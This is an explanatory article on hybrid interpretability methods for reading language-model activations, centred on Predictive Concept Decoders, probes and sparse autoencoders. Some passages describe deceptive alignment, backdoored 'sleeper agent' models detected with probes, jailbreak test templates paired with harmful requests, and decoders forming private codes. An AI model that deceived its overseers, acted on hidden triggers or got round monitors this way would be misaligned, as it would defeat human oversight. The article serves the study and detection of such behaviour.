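# Hybrid interpretability designs: answering questions about a language model's activations through sparse concepts

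## What are probes, sparse dictionaries and natural-language decoders, and why combine them?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Hybrid interpretability designs are methods for reading a language model's internal state that combine two of three simpler methods. A probe is a small classifier that tests for one property. A sparse dictionary is a large learned list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A natural-language decoder is a second language model that describes the first model's internal state in words.

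Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Reading the model's internal state could reveal whether it shares them, provided that the reading is accurate and people can check it.

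### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer holds an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector of each token separately. Both modules add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

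h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, written a in the formulas below, is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. The subject model is the model whose activations researchers want to interpret. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, as their subject model.

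A single number in such a list rarely has one meaning, because individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Researchers call this polysemanticity. Many methods therefore search for directions in the space of activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ, and the dot product φ·a measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions. Their evidence is that linear classifiers can detect many properties and that adding a direction to an activation can shift a model's output in the expected way. There are substantial counterexamples to the strong form, that all concepts have such directions.

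An example from Huang and colleagues' test data can illustrate all the methods. A system message, the instruction that precedes a conversation, states that the user is a woman. The user then reports brain fog and difficulty concentrating and asks what might help, without mentioning gender. A researcher wants to determine from the activations on the user's message, without asking the model, whether the model assumes the user is a woman, since that assumption can shape its replies.

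### A probe returns a score

A linear probe for this question computes

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where w is a vector as long as the activation, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. To build the probe, a researcher collects many conversations, labels each one according to whether the model assumes a female user, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. Given a new activation, the probe returns a score. A value near 1 means "woman".

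The labels are hard to get because they have to describe the model's assumption about the user's gender, which may differ from the actual gender and which nobody can look up. For SynthSys, a dataset of conversations with assumed user attributes, the creators asked the subject model several questions about each conversation and kept only the conversations in which its answers agreed with the attribute. Huang and colleagues, who used the dataset, describe the labels as noisy.

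A probe can be very easy to build and very accurate when a good contrast is available. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. They took the average activation on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the examples that defined it. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. They attributed the result to triggered and normal activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them.

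High accuracy shows that a property is decodable from the activations. It does not show that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may rely on something that merely goes along with the property, such as a topic that women raise more often in the training conversations. Researchers have a direct test for use, amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction from the activation,

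ã = a − ((a·w) / ‖w‖²) w

and then looks for a change in the model's output. A change is evidence that the model relied on the information. No change settles little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

A probe's main limit compared with other methods is that it detects only the property its training labels describe. A probe for the user's gender doesn't detect what the model has assumed about the user's age, or any other assumption that nobody thought to look for.

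### A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from activations without labels. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns by trying to reconstruct its own input:

z = f(W_enc a + b)

â = W_dec z

The matrix W_enc turns the activation into a much longer vector, and the function f sets many of its entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary feature on the current token. Each column of W_dec is the corresponding feature direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation â. (Some versions also add a constant offset to â.) In the standard form, training minimises

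‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more natural penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it. With the sum, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the feature directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or including that length in the penalty. A widely used variant, the top-k SAE, has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero.

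Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code, which no one had specified beforehand. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

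For the message about brain fog, an SAE would return a list of active features and their strengths. One feature might respond to female pronouns, and others to medical complaints or requests for advice. The SAE may not have a feature for the user's assumed gender. The features are also unnamed at first, so each entry is only an index and a strength.

To attach a name, researchers collect the text passages on which a feature is most active and have a language model write a short description of what they share. This is the feature label. The usual measure of its quality is the auto-interp score, which comes from a simple test. A simulator, again a language model, receives the label and some new passages, with no access to the feature itself, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity:

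score = corr(z_predicted, z_actual)

A score of 1 means the label lets the simulator predict perfectly when the feature's activation rises and falls, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help. The method comes from 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that the scores were low, with only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reaching 0.8. They add that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may reflect its ability to match patterns as much as the quality of the label. Others have since replaced the graded prediction with a yes-or-no judgement on whether a passage activates the feature.

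An explanation can be faithful to what an activation contains or to how the activation affects the model's output. The auto-interp score bears only on the first kind of faithfulness, because it compares a label with the places where a feature is active. A label that scores well could still be wrong about how the feature affects the model's replies. Testing that requires an intervention, such as raising the feature's strength and watching the output.

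### An answering decoder returns a sentence

An answering decoder is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gave this task its name, which also refers to the paper's method of training a decoder directly on raw activations, without a dictionary.

A language model ordinarily turns each token of its prompt into a word embedding, the vector that enters the bottom of the model (layer 0). In LatentQA, the subject model first reads a text, and the researcher saves its activations from a middle layer (layer 15). A copy of the same model, the decoder, then receives these activations at layer 0 in place of word embeddings at some positions, followed by the question as normal text. The decoder then runs as any language model does, generating an answer one token at a time.

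An earlier method, Patchscopes, had inserted activations into an untrained copy and relied on the model's existing abilities. The trouble is that a vector from one context and layer, dropped into a different prompt, is unlike anything the model met during its own training, and its output can degrade. Pan and colleagues trained the decoder for the job. Their dataset held 16,732 examples, each with a question and its correct answer y, and the training minimised the usual language-model loss

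− Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), question, activations)

so that the right answer became more probable given the activations. One training prompt told the subject model to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. The matching question asked how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentioned a sense of self-assured victory. A commercial language model wrote both the prompts and the question-answer pairs.

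In the running example, the decoder is asked whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender for the user, with "female", "male", "non-binary" and "none of the above" as options. A decoder can also answer freely in a sentence. Huang and colleagues tested decoders on this question after training them on 78 other attributes, such as employment and marital status, but not on gender or age. A probe could not be tested this way, because it must be trained on examples of the property it detects.

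It is hard to tell where a decoder's answer comes from. Pan and colleagues concede that nobody has ground truth for what an activation means, so the decoder may hallucinate, and the ICLR 2026 abstract of *LatentQA* calls the training data pseudo-labeled. A decoder can also reconstruct the text that the subject model read and infer a plausible answer from it, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found this failure to be severe and common. Huang and colleagues passed on only the activations from the user's message, which leaves out the words of the system message. But attention has already carried information from the system message into those activations, so the answer "female" would look the same whether the decoder had found the model's assumption or only recovered the sentence that caused it.

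### Three trade-offs

For training, a probe needs labelled examples of one property, an SAE needs a large body of text to run through the subject model, and an answering decoder needs question-answer pairs. Their outputs also differ, and the differences come down to three trade-offs that hybrid designs try to ease.

A researcher can look for a property chosen in advance or search without specifying one. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration and supervised methods such as linear probes when the concept of interest is already known. Feldhus and Kopf see probing's fixed set of concepts as a drawback because it may miss representations that the model has developed on its own. An open search, however, may never find what a safety team needs to know, or may leave it hard to find among millions of other features.

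The more a method can express about a model's activations, the fewer of its answers anyone can verify. A probe gives only a crude score, but a few hundred held-out labels show how often it is right. A natural-language decoder can produce a sentence such as "the model has accepted the user's story and is hiding a doubt about it", but no one has prepared a test set for that kind of claim.

Reconstruction needs no human labels, because the activation is its own target, and neither does predicting the next word of a web page. These training signals are almost unlimited, but training on them optimizes for good reconstruction or prediction, which is not the same as making true statements about the model. Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary and treat the training loss as a useful proxy. Ground truth exists mostly in small, artificial settings, such as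 those where researchers have planted the fact that the method should find.

A hybrid resolves one of these trade-offs when it achieves both competing goals, each nearly as well as the best specialised method, and no later step brings the original difficulty back. It relocates the trade-off when the same difficulty reappears at another stage. For example, open discovery with an SAE moves the need for labels from training to feature selection. The SAE trains without gender labels, but someone must then find the feature that tracks the user's assumed gender. To measure whether their learned concepts covered such attributes, Huang and colleagues set up a balanced yes-or-no task for each attribute, fitted a threshold to each concept's activity, and reported the held-out accuracy of the best concept. This is a sensible test, but it is also a probe with a single input, so it requires labels.

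Moving a difficulty from one stage to another can still help. If picking a feature takes twenty labelled examples and training a probe takes two thousand, the user needs far fewer labels. The difficulty may also be easier to inspect at the new stage. But some labels are still necessary, and the evidence for a hybrid has to cover the stage to which the difficulty has moved.

### The concept bottleneck

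Several hybrids share an idea that predates their present forms, the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers of the form f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a set of concepts named in advance by people, and f receives only those concepts when it makes the final prediction. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the prediction was the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, they were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the prediction was one of 200 species. Training required concept labels for the images, and the joint version minimised the error on the final answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. The joint model's accuracy was close to that of a standard network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on x-rays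 and a misclassification rate of 19.9% against 17.5% on birds. Because f uses only the concepts, a radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was an artefact could correct that one value and see the prediction change.

The versions in which f could not influence the concepts did worse on birds, with errors of about 24%. Joint training recovered most of the loss by letting the network adjust its concepts to suit the final task, but this makes it unclear what the adjusted concepts still mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined trained models of this type and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. Part of the problem may be that Koh and colleagues passed on concepts as real numbers, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. A real number can carry more information than "bone spur"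 or "no bone spur", and whatever reads it can learn to use the extra information. Information that passes through the bottleneck without being part of the concepts' stated meanings is called leakage, and it matters for every design meant to provide an explanation through a short list.

Later methods turn existing networks into concept bottleneck models with fewer annotations. The Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) of Huang and colleagues departs further from the original design because it learns its concepts without labels and uses them to explain a separate subject model, passing a sparse list of them to a decoder that answers questions. Other hybrids combine the same simpler methods differently. Two related designs use no list of concepts and are useful mainly for comparison. Activation oracles, from *Activation Oracles* (2025), are LatentQA decoders with more varied training, and natural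 language autoencoders (NLAs) turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation.

| Hybrid family | Methods it joins | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Answering decoder behind a sparse concept bottleneck (PCD) | Sparse dictionary and answering decoder | A sentence, with the short list of concepts behind it |
| Dictionary features named by a language model | Sparse dictionary and natural-language description | A list of features with labels |
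| Questions answered from named features | Labelled sparse dictionary and a language model that reads the labels | A sentence based on feature labels |
| Probe built from, or started at, dictionary directions | Sparse dictionary and probe | A score, with a link to particular features |

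## How can a decoder be made to answer from a short list of concepts?

A LatentQA decoder receives the whole activation, so a person cannot see which of its thousands of numbers led to the answer. In the Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), an encoder first converts each activation into a few active concepts, and the decoder answers questions using only those concepts. Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, then trained the decoder further on questions about the subject model.

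### The encoder and the decoder

The encoder is a single linear layer followed by a selection step. It takes the activation a at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about halfway up the model's 32 layers, and computes

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept, and each row is a direction in activation space. Multiplying W_enc by the activation a gives every concept a score, which is higher the further a extends along that concept's direction. The vector b adds a learned offset to each score. TopK keeps the k largest scores, with k = 16, and sets the other 32,752 to zero. W_emb then turns the 16 remaining scores into a vector of 4,096 numbers. In a toy version with six concepts and k = 2, if the scores were 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.1, TopK would keep only the second and fourth. The output a′ would be 3.1 times the second column of W_emb plus 1.7 times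 the fourth.

A top-k SAE does almost the same calculation, but its output has to match its input activation. In a PCD, a′ only has to be useful to the language model that receives it. The model takes in a′ at layer 0 in place of word embeddings, as in Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method. Each column of W_emb therefore works rather like the embedding of a new word, and each position in the decoder's input holds a weighted blend of 16 such embeddings.

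The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to retrain a large network. The original weight matrices stay fixed, and training learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. Here r is the rank of the correction, and α, which Huang and colleagues set to 32, scales its size. With r = 16, for example, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The decoder keeps nearly everything the subject model learned about language and only has to learn to read concept vectors. Varying the rank had no clear effect on how interpretable the encoder's concepts became.

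Only the decoder receives the question, as ordinary text after the concept vectors. If the encoder received it too, training could teach the encoder to answer the question itself. It might use one concept for "yes" and another for "no", and the list would then contain an answer but no evidence for it. Huang and colleagues keep the question from the encoder because the encoder must then produce a list that serves many different questions.

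The decoder never receives the raw activation, so anything it states about the subject model must come from the listed concepts or from its own general knowledge. The bottleneck does not prevent the decoder from relying on general knowledge alone. For example, a decoder asked why a model refused to explain how to build a bomb could produce a plausible answer without any concepts.

The list is also only short for a single token. The message about brain fog in the running example has roughly a dozen tokens, so the decoder receives about 200 concept entries for it, some of them repeats. A message of 200 tokens would produce 3,200 entries. Someone who wants to check an answer needs a way to rank or group these entries, and the architecture does not provide one.

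### Pretraining on web text

Good question-and-answer data about a model's internal state is scarce, so Huang and colleagues started with a task that needs no labels. They took passages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and cut each into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder converts the activations at the middle tokens into concepts, and the decoder must predict the suffix from those concepts, one token at a time. If the passage is a recipe, the middle might describe mixing the butter and sugar, and the decoder would have to predict the words that follow without the earlier text.

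The training loss is

L = − Σ_t log p_D(s_t | s_1 … s_(t−1), E(a_1 … a_16))

where s_t is the suffix token at position t, E is the encoder, and p_D is the probability that the decoder assigns. The decoder does receive the suffix tokens before position t. Huang and colleagues suggest thinking of them as the "question" and of s_t as the "answer", which makes every position in a web page a small exercise in answering from concepts.

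The prefix does not enter the loss directly, but it affects the middle activations that the encoder receives. Through attention, these activations pick up information from the prefix that the middle words don't contain, such as the topic of the page or the name of the person under discussion. Encoding this information helps the decoder, so training somewhat favors an encoder that captures more than the current word.

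At the start of training, the rows of W_enc are random unit vectors, W_emb is the transpose of W_enc, and b is zero. Training then updates both matrices along with the adapter by backpropagating the decoder's prediction error through the 16 selected concepts. Huang and colleagues put a minimal system message and the user-turn marker before each passage, because the subject model had been trained for conversation. They trained separate PCDs on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens, and used the 72-million run for all later experiments because the measured interpretability of the concepts levelled off beyond about 100 million tokens. If the budget counts tokens that pass through the encoder, as it does for their SAE baselines, that run would work out to 4.5 million passages, or about 35,000 training steps at their batch size of 128.

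This stage does not quite match the description of a system that learns to predict a model's behaviour. The suffix is what the author of the web page wrote, which may differ from what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues did try the more literal objective. They trained the decoder to match the subject model's own probabilities for each next token, minimising

L_KL = Σ_t KL( p_S(· | s_1 … s_(t−1)) ‖ p_D(· | s_1 … s_(t−1), E(a_1 … a_16)) )

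where p_S is the subject model's distribution and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They expected an improvement, but the interpretability scores levelled off earlier and the results were slightly worse, so they kept the web text as the target. On ordinary text the two targets mostly agree, because a good language model predicts web pages well. They come apart where the model is wrong or behaves oddly, and those are the cases a safety researcher cares about. The pretrained decoder has learned to use the model's activations to predict the world's text, and only the next stage of training concerns the model itself.

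### Concepts that go dead

Selecting only the top 16 concepts can leave others permanently unused, a problem that also occurs in SAEs. A concept that misses the list contributes nothing to a′, so the next-token loss gives no signal about how to improve it. If the activations and the other concepts drift away from it, it may never make the list again. When Huang and colleagues took no countermeasure, nearly a third of the 32,768 concepts died this way in the 72-million-token run.

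They count a concept as dead if it has not reached the top 16 for any of the last million tokens. This test is lenient, since each concept would appear about 490 times in a million tokens if all were used equally often (arithmetic). Dead concepts waste space in the dictionary and tend to have lower auto-interp scores.

The remedy is an auxiliary loss, a second term added to the main one:

L_aux = − (ε / k_aux) Σ_(i in I) w_i · a

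Here w_i is the row of W_enc for concept i. For each activation a, I is the set of k_aux = 500 dead concepts whose directions have the largest dot product with a, which are the ones closest to becoming active. Reducing this loss moves each of these directions towards a, and ε = 0.0001 keeps the steps small. After enough steps on similar activations, a concept's score rises into the top 16. The next-token loss then trains it like any other active concept, and it leaves the dead set.

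With this term, over 90% of the concepts stayed active in the 72-million-token run, and the result did not depend much on the values of ε and k_aux. The auto-interp score and the dictionary's coverage of user attributes also rose between 36 and 72 million tokens, whereas without the term the score levelled off and coverage fell. The auxiliary loss only encourages concepts to be active, so the revived concepts could have duplicated their neighbours, but the improvement in coverage is evidence that many did not.

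Huang and colleagues tried two simpler remedies, but neither effectively reduced the number of dead concepts. The first was to rescale all rows of W_enc to the same length before the selection, since longer rows produce larger scores and a few of them might crowd out the rest. The second, taken from earlier work on SAEs, was to start with a large number of active concepts and lower it to k over the first 10% of training. They did not try the auxiliary loss that is standard for top-k SAEs, which makes dead features help with the reconstruction. A PCD has no reconstruction, and an equivalent loss would have needed twice as many passes through the decoder, the part of the system that takes the most compute.

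### Finetuning on questions about users

After pretraining, the decoder can continue a text from concepts, but it has not been trained to answer questions about the model that produced them. It learns to do this from SynthSys, a dataset that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* to study what assistants assume about the people they talk to. They were concerned that such assumptions can distort a model's behaviour, for instance when a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears.

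Each example contains a dialogue in which the model has assumed an attribute of the user, followed by a question about that assumption and the answer. The hint can be less direct than in the brain fog example. One system message, for instance, mentions session data that points to "male-pattern genetic predispositions". Huang and colleagues held out gender and age for testing.

The consistency filter behind the labels removes dialogues in which the model ignored the hint, so in every dialogue that remains, the model's apparent belief matches the attribute hinted at in the text. A decoder that only recovers the hint would be right on all of them, so training does not favour one that detects the model's belief. Dialogues in which the model demonstrably assumes a different attribute from the one hinted at would distinguish the two decoders, but the filter discards them.

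The encoder stays frozen during this stage, and only the decoder's adapter is trained. Huang and colleagues reason that the encoder should already have learned interpretable concepts, so the decoder only needs to get better at answering. Freezing also helps because an encoder trained on 78 multiple-choice questions could gradually start encoding the answers in its concepts, which would undo the benefit of hiding the question from it. Half of the training sequences are still web text, to limit how much the decoder forgets.

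Pretraining the encoder and decoder together seems to be necessary. When Huang and colleagues replaced the learned encoder with the frozen weights of their best SAE and trained only the decoder, the decoder did poorly on the held-out attributes. Even a sparse list of good features apparently has to suit the decoder.

### How much information fits through the bottleneck?

Whether a limit of 16 active concepts out of 32,768 is severe depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop the decoder from reconstructing the input text and answering from that, we should compare how much information a list of concepts can hold with how much the text contains.

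The figures below are arithmetic from the published settings and do not measure what a trained PCD transmits. The number of different sets of 16 concepts is the binomial coefficient C(32768, 16), and its base-2 logarithm gives the capacity in bits:

log₂ C(32768, 16) ≈ 196 bits per token

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing the inputs of AI agents, gives the corresponding formula for text. A sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can carry at most n log₂ V bits. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits.

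| Passed to the decoder | Bits per token | Bits over 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | 17 | 272 |
| 1 active concept | 15 | 240 |
| 2 active concepts | 29 | 464 |
| 16 active concepts | 196 | about 3,100 |
| The raw activation, at 16 bits per number | 65,536 | about 1,050,000 |

The bottleneck has less than 1/300 of the raw activation's capacity, but that is still large compared with the text. The concept lists for the 16 middle tokens have room for the middle segment more than eleven times over, and could hold the prefix as well. These figures leave out the strengths of the concepts, which the decoder also receives. If it could distinguish only four levels of strength, each token would carry another 32 bits. By this count, only k = 1 would make the list too small to identify an arbitrary text. Real text is far more predictable than a random sequence of tokens, so even k = 1 would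 not be restrictive enough in practice.

Capacity is an upper limit on how much information gets through. The actual amount depends on what the encoder can express and what the decoder can use, as *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* notes for its own setting. A PCD's encoder is linear and handles each token separately, and concepts that point in similar directions tend to be active together, so most possible lists will never occur. The true figure must therefore be well below 196 bits per token, but it would have to be less than one eleventh of 196 bits to rule out recovery of the text.

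The pretraining objective makes it more likely that the middle tokens can be recovered from the concept list. The suffix begins right after the middle, and the words just before a piece of text are usually the best clue to what it says. A decoder that could read off the 16 middle tokens exactly would be an ordinary language model with a short context, and would predict the suffix quite well. The loss therefore favours concepts that identify words. Some of the feature labels that Huang and colleagues print fit this, such as one for the words "purse" and "handbag" and another for the token "Jeff". Huang and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to train a decoder to reproduce the middle tokens from the concept list and count how many it gets right.

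Researchers working on concept bottlenecks in image classifiers had already run into the same difficulty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter variant of these models that passes on each concept only as present or absent. This improvised limit on information is a real one for a classifier with ten or a hundred concepts. In a PCD, it would remove the strengths but leave the 196 bits untouched, because most of the capacity comes from the size of the dictionary rather than the precision of the numbers.

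Sparsity keeps the list short enough for a person to read, which is an advantage over a raw activation, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoder's answer came from the list.

### Why train on prediction, and legible to whom?

Huang and colleagues designed the PCD as an alternative to interpretability agents, which are language models that propose and test hypotheses about another model's components. People build these agents by hand from off-the-shelf models that weren't trained for this work. A system can instead learn from data to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, because anyone can run the model and check the prediction. Every run of the subject model supplies training material, so the method should improve with more computation and no more human effort. Huang and colleagues also make the strong claim that if an assistant succeeds at such tasks, "its competence implies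 understanding".

The inference is sound only if the task requires understanding the model's internal state. A decoder that recovers the prompt and predicts how a typical chatbot would respond will also make many correct, checkable predictions. Some of the other tasks that Huang and colleagues propose would be harder to pass this way. In one, an agent receives a description of a behaviour and chooses neurons to switch off. It is trained with a reward if that behaviour changes and a penalty if unrelated behaviour changes too. In another, an agent transplants part of an activation to transfer a given trait from one context to another. The prompt does not reveal which neurons to switch off, so success at these tasks would be better evidence that the agent has learned about the mechanism.

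The argument for the bottleneck comes from assistance games, a framework from AI safety research in which an assistant and a person share a goal that only the person fully knows. In a PCD, the encoder is the assistant. It doesn't know the question, and training rewards it when its concepts help the decoder answer. Huang and colleagues say this makes the concepts "legible to whatever decoder is used". If the decoder were a human, the concepts would be legible to humans by design. The decoder is instead a language model, which Huang and colleagues call a very rough proxy for a human. On this view, a linear encoder is good enough if it yields a summary that people can inspect and the decoder can use, whether or not it matches how networks really represent things.

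How rough the proxy is matters a great deal, because two networks trained together can develop a convention that no one else understands. Dingeto (2026) demonstrated this for natural language autoencoders in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. In an artificial setting where each activation's true content was known, all five standard training runs produced what he calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. When a separately trained model rebuilt the activations from the text instead, the share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

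Dingeto did not test PCDs, which have both advantages and disadvantages relative to an autoencoder that writes in English. A PCD's encoder cannot compose sentences, and it stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions. But an independent reader can interpret the autoencoder's English, whereas a PCD's concepts begin as numbered directions with no meaning, and the decoder learns to use them from scratch alongside the encoder. A separate process labels the concepts later, and the decoder never uses those labels. The closest equivalent to Dingeto's swap would be to give only the labels to an independent model and check whether it reaches the same answers.

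Good answers from the decoder don't show that it relies on meanings a person would recognise, either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a useful control for image classifiers, which replaces the learned concepts with meaningless random projections. If a classifier remains accurate with these projections, its accuracy is not evidence that the learned concepts mean what their names suggest. The poor result with the frozen SAE shows that a PCD's decoder depends on which encoder it gets, but not that recognisable meanings explain this dependence. If anything, the result suggests that they don't, since people could also interpret the SAE's features, yet the decoder could make little use of them.

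### Proposed extensions

The encoder now treats each token separately. Huang and colleagues suggest several changes, including replacing it with a small transformer that could combine information across tokens, so that a concept might stand for something a whole sentence conveys. This could also shorten the list of concepts for a long message. But a more powerful encoder could do more of the reasoning itself, and its concepts would be harder to trace back to the activation than those computed with a single dot product.

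Huang and colleagues would also like the bottleneck to express relations. An unordered list of the concepts "doctor", "patient" and "blame" does not show who blames whom. Structured propositions could show this, and might need fewer elements than a list with a separate concept for each combination. Huang and colleagues add that the value of such extensions depends on how much they help people understand the subject model, not on how elegant the architecture is.

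Another proposal is to read several layers at once. The present encoder misses whatever the subject model computes after layer 15, unless traces of it are already present at that layer. Choi and colleagues previously extended LatentQA to all layers and found that the decoder became substantially better at steering the subject model. This is encouraging, but steering is a different task from answering questions. A multi-layer PCD would also need either a larger dictionary or concepts that mean the same thing across layers.

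No published work appears to have built a PCD with any of these extensions. The closest work changes one part of the design and leaves out another. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes two methods, Rep2Text and UAV, that place a richer adapter between the activations and the decoder. Rep2Text uses a multi-layer perceptron, and UAV uses a Q-Former, a small transformer that extracts a fixed number of vectors from its input. Both can connect a decoder to a different subject model, but they give it continuous vectors, not a list of concepts that a person could inspect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include early work on turn-averaged SAEs, which, judging by their name, summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary. An SAE of this kind would still need a decoder trained to answer from its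 features.

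## How much accuracy does the concept bottleneck cost?

A PCD's decoder receives much less information than a LatentQA decoder, so we would expect it to answer less accurately. Huang and colleagues compared them on four tasks: reading a model's assumptions about the user, recognising a jailbreak, revealing a secret hint, and naming a concept injected into the activations. The decoders had been trained on only the first task.

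The main baseline is a LatentQA decoder that trained on the same web text and the same questions but has no encoder. In a second comparison, Huang and colleagues kept the trained PCD and removed its bottleneck at test time. They replaced both of the encoder's matrices with the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged, and dropped the selection step:

W_enc = W_emb = I, so a′ = a

The decoder then receives the raw activation, although it was never trained on raw activations. The first comparison shows whether a user would get better answers from a decoder built without a bottleneck. The second shows whether the encoder discards information that this decoder could have used. Huang and colleagues plot most of their results and give few exact scores.

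### User attributes

In the first task, the decoders answered multiple-choice questions about gender and age, the two held-out attributes. With little pretraining, the PCD did poorly compared with LatentQA. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, the two were comparable, so the bottleneck did not clearly reduce accuracy on this task.

Removing the bottleneck at test time improved the PCD's accuracy after 18 million tokens of pretraining but reduced it after 36 and 72 million. Early on, the encoder's summary was apparently so poor that the decoder did better even with an unfamiliar raw activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns to pass on relevant information more effectively. The decoder may also have become more specialised in reading concept vectors, which would make raw activations harder for it to use.

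Two attributes are a small sample, and they may not be very new to the decoder. For example, questions about employment and marital status involve retired and widowed users, so a decoder trained on those questions has probably learned something about age. If both decoders only recover the hint in the system message, the result shows only that the hint gets through the bottleneck.

The frozen SAE encoder did poorly on the same questions. This is surprising because an SAE's output approximates the original activation, which the LatentQA decoder reads well. If the decoder in this test received the SAE's reconstruction â, the input format is unlikely to explain the failure. More likely, the SAE discarded information needed to answer the questions.

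Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how that can happen even when a reconstruction looks good. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one tracking the topic and the other the user's assumed gender. One SAE makes a small error in the first number, and another makes an equally large error in the second. Their squared reconstruction errors are identical, but only the second has damaged the information about gender. Deshpande measures the damage to a property y as

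d(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

where K_X y is the set of predictions from the best regularised linear probe for y on the original activations X, and K_X̂ y is the same for a probe refitted to the reconstructions X̂. He proves that two sparse codes with equal error and equal sparsity can differ in which properties they damage. He then added a penalty for such damage to the training of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Across three pairs of runs, average damage fell by 10.6–11.4% with no increase in reconstruction error.

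His result concerns linear probes on a small, old model, so it only suggests why a language-model decoder might struggle with an SAE's output. Huang and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the same limited supply of web text as the PCD. An SAE trained on much more data might keep more of the information about users.

### Jailbreak awareness

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse to. Huang and colleagues combined three published attack templates, called 3 Words, Distractors and Dream, with 50 harmful requests that Llama usually refuses. For each combination, they sampled up to ten replies, stopping when GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model, judged that the attack had succeeded. They dropped the small minority of combinations that never succeeded.

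The decoder received the activations on the prompt but not those on the reply. It answered the basic question, "What is the assistant thinking about right now?", five times for each prompt, giving up to 750 answers per method. GPT-5-mini counted an answer as showing awareness only if it explicitly named the full harmful action.

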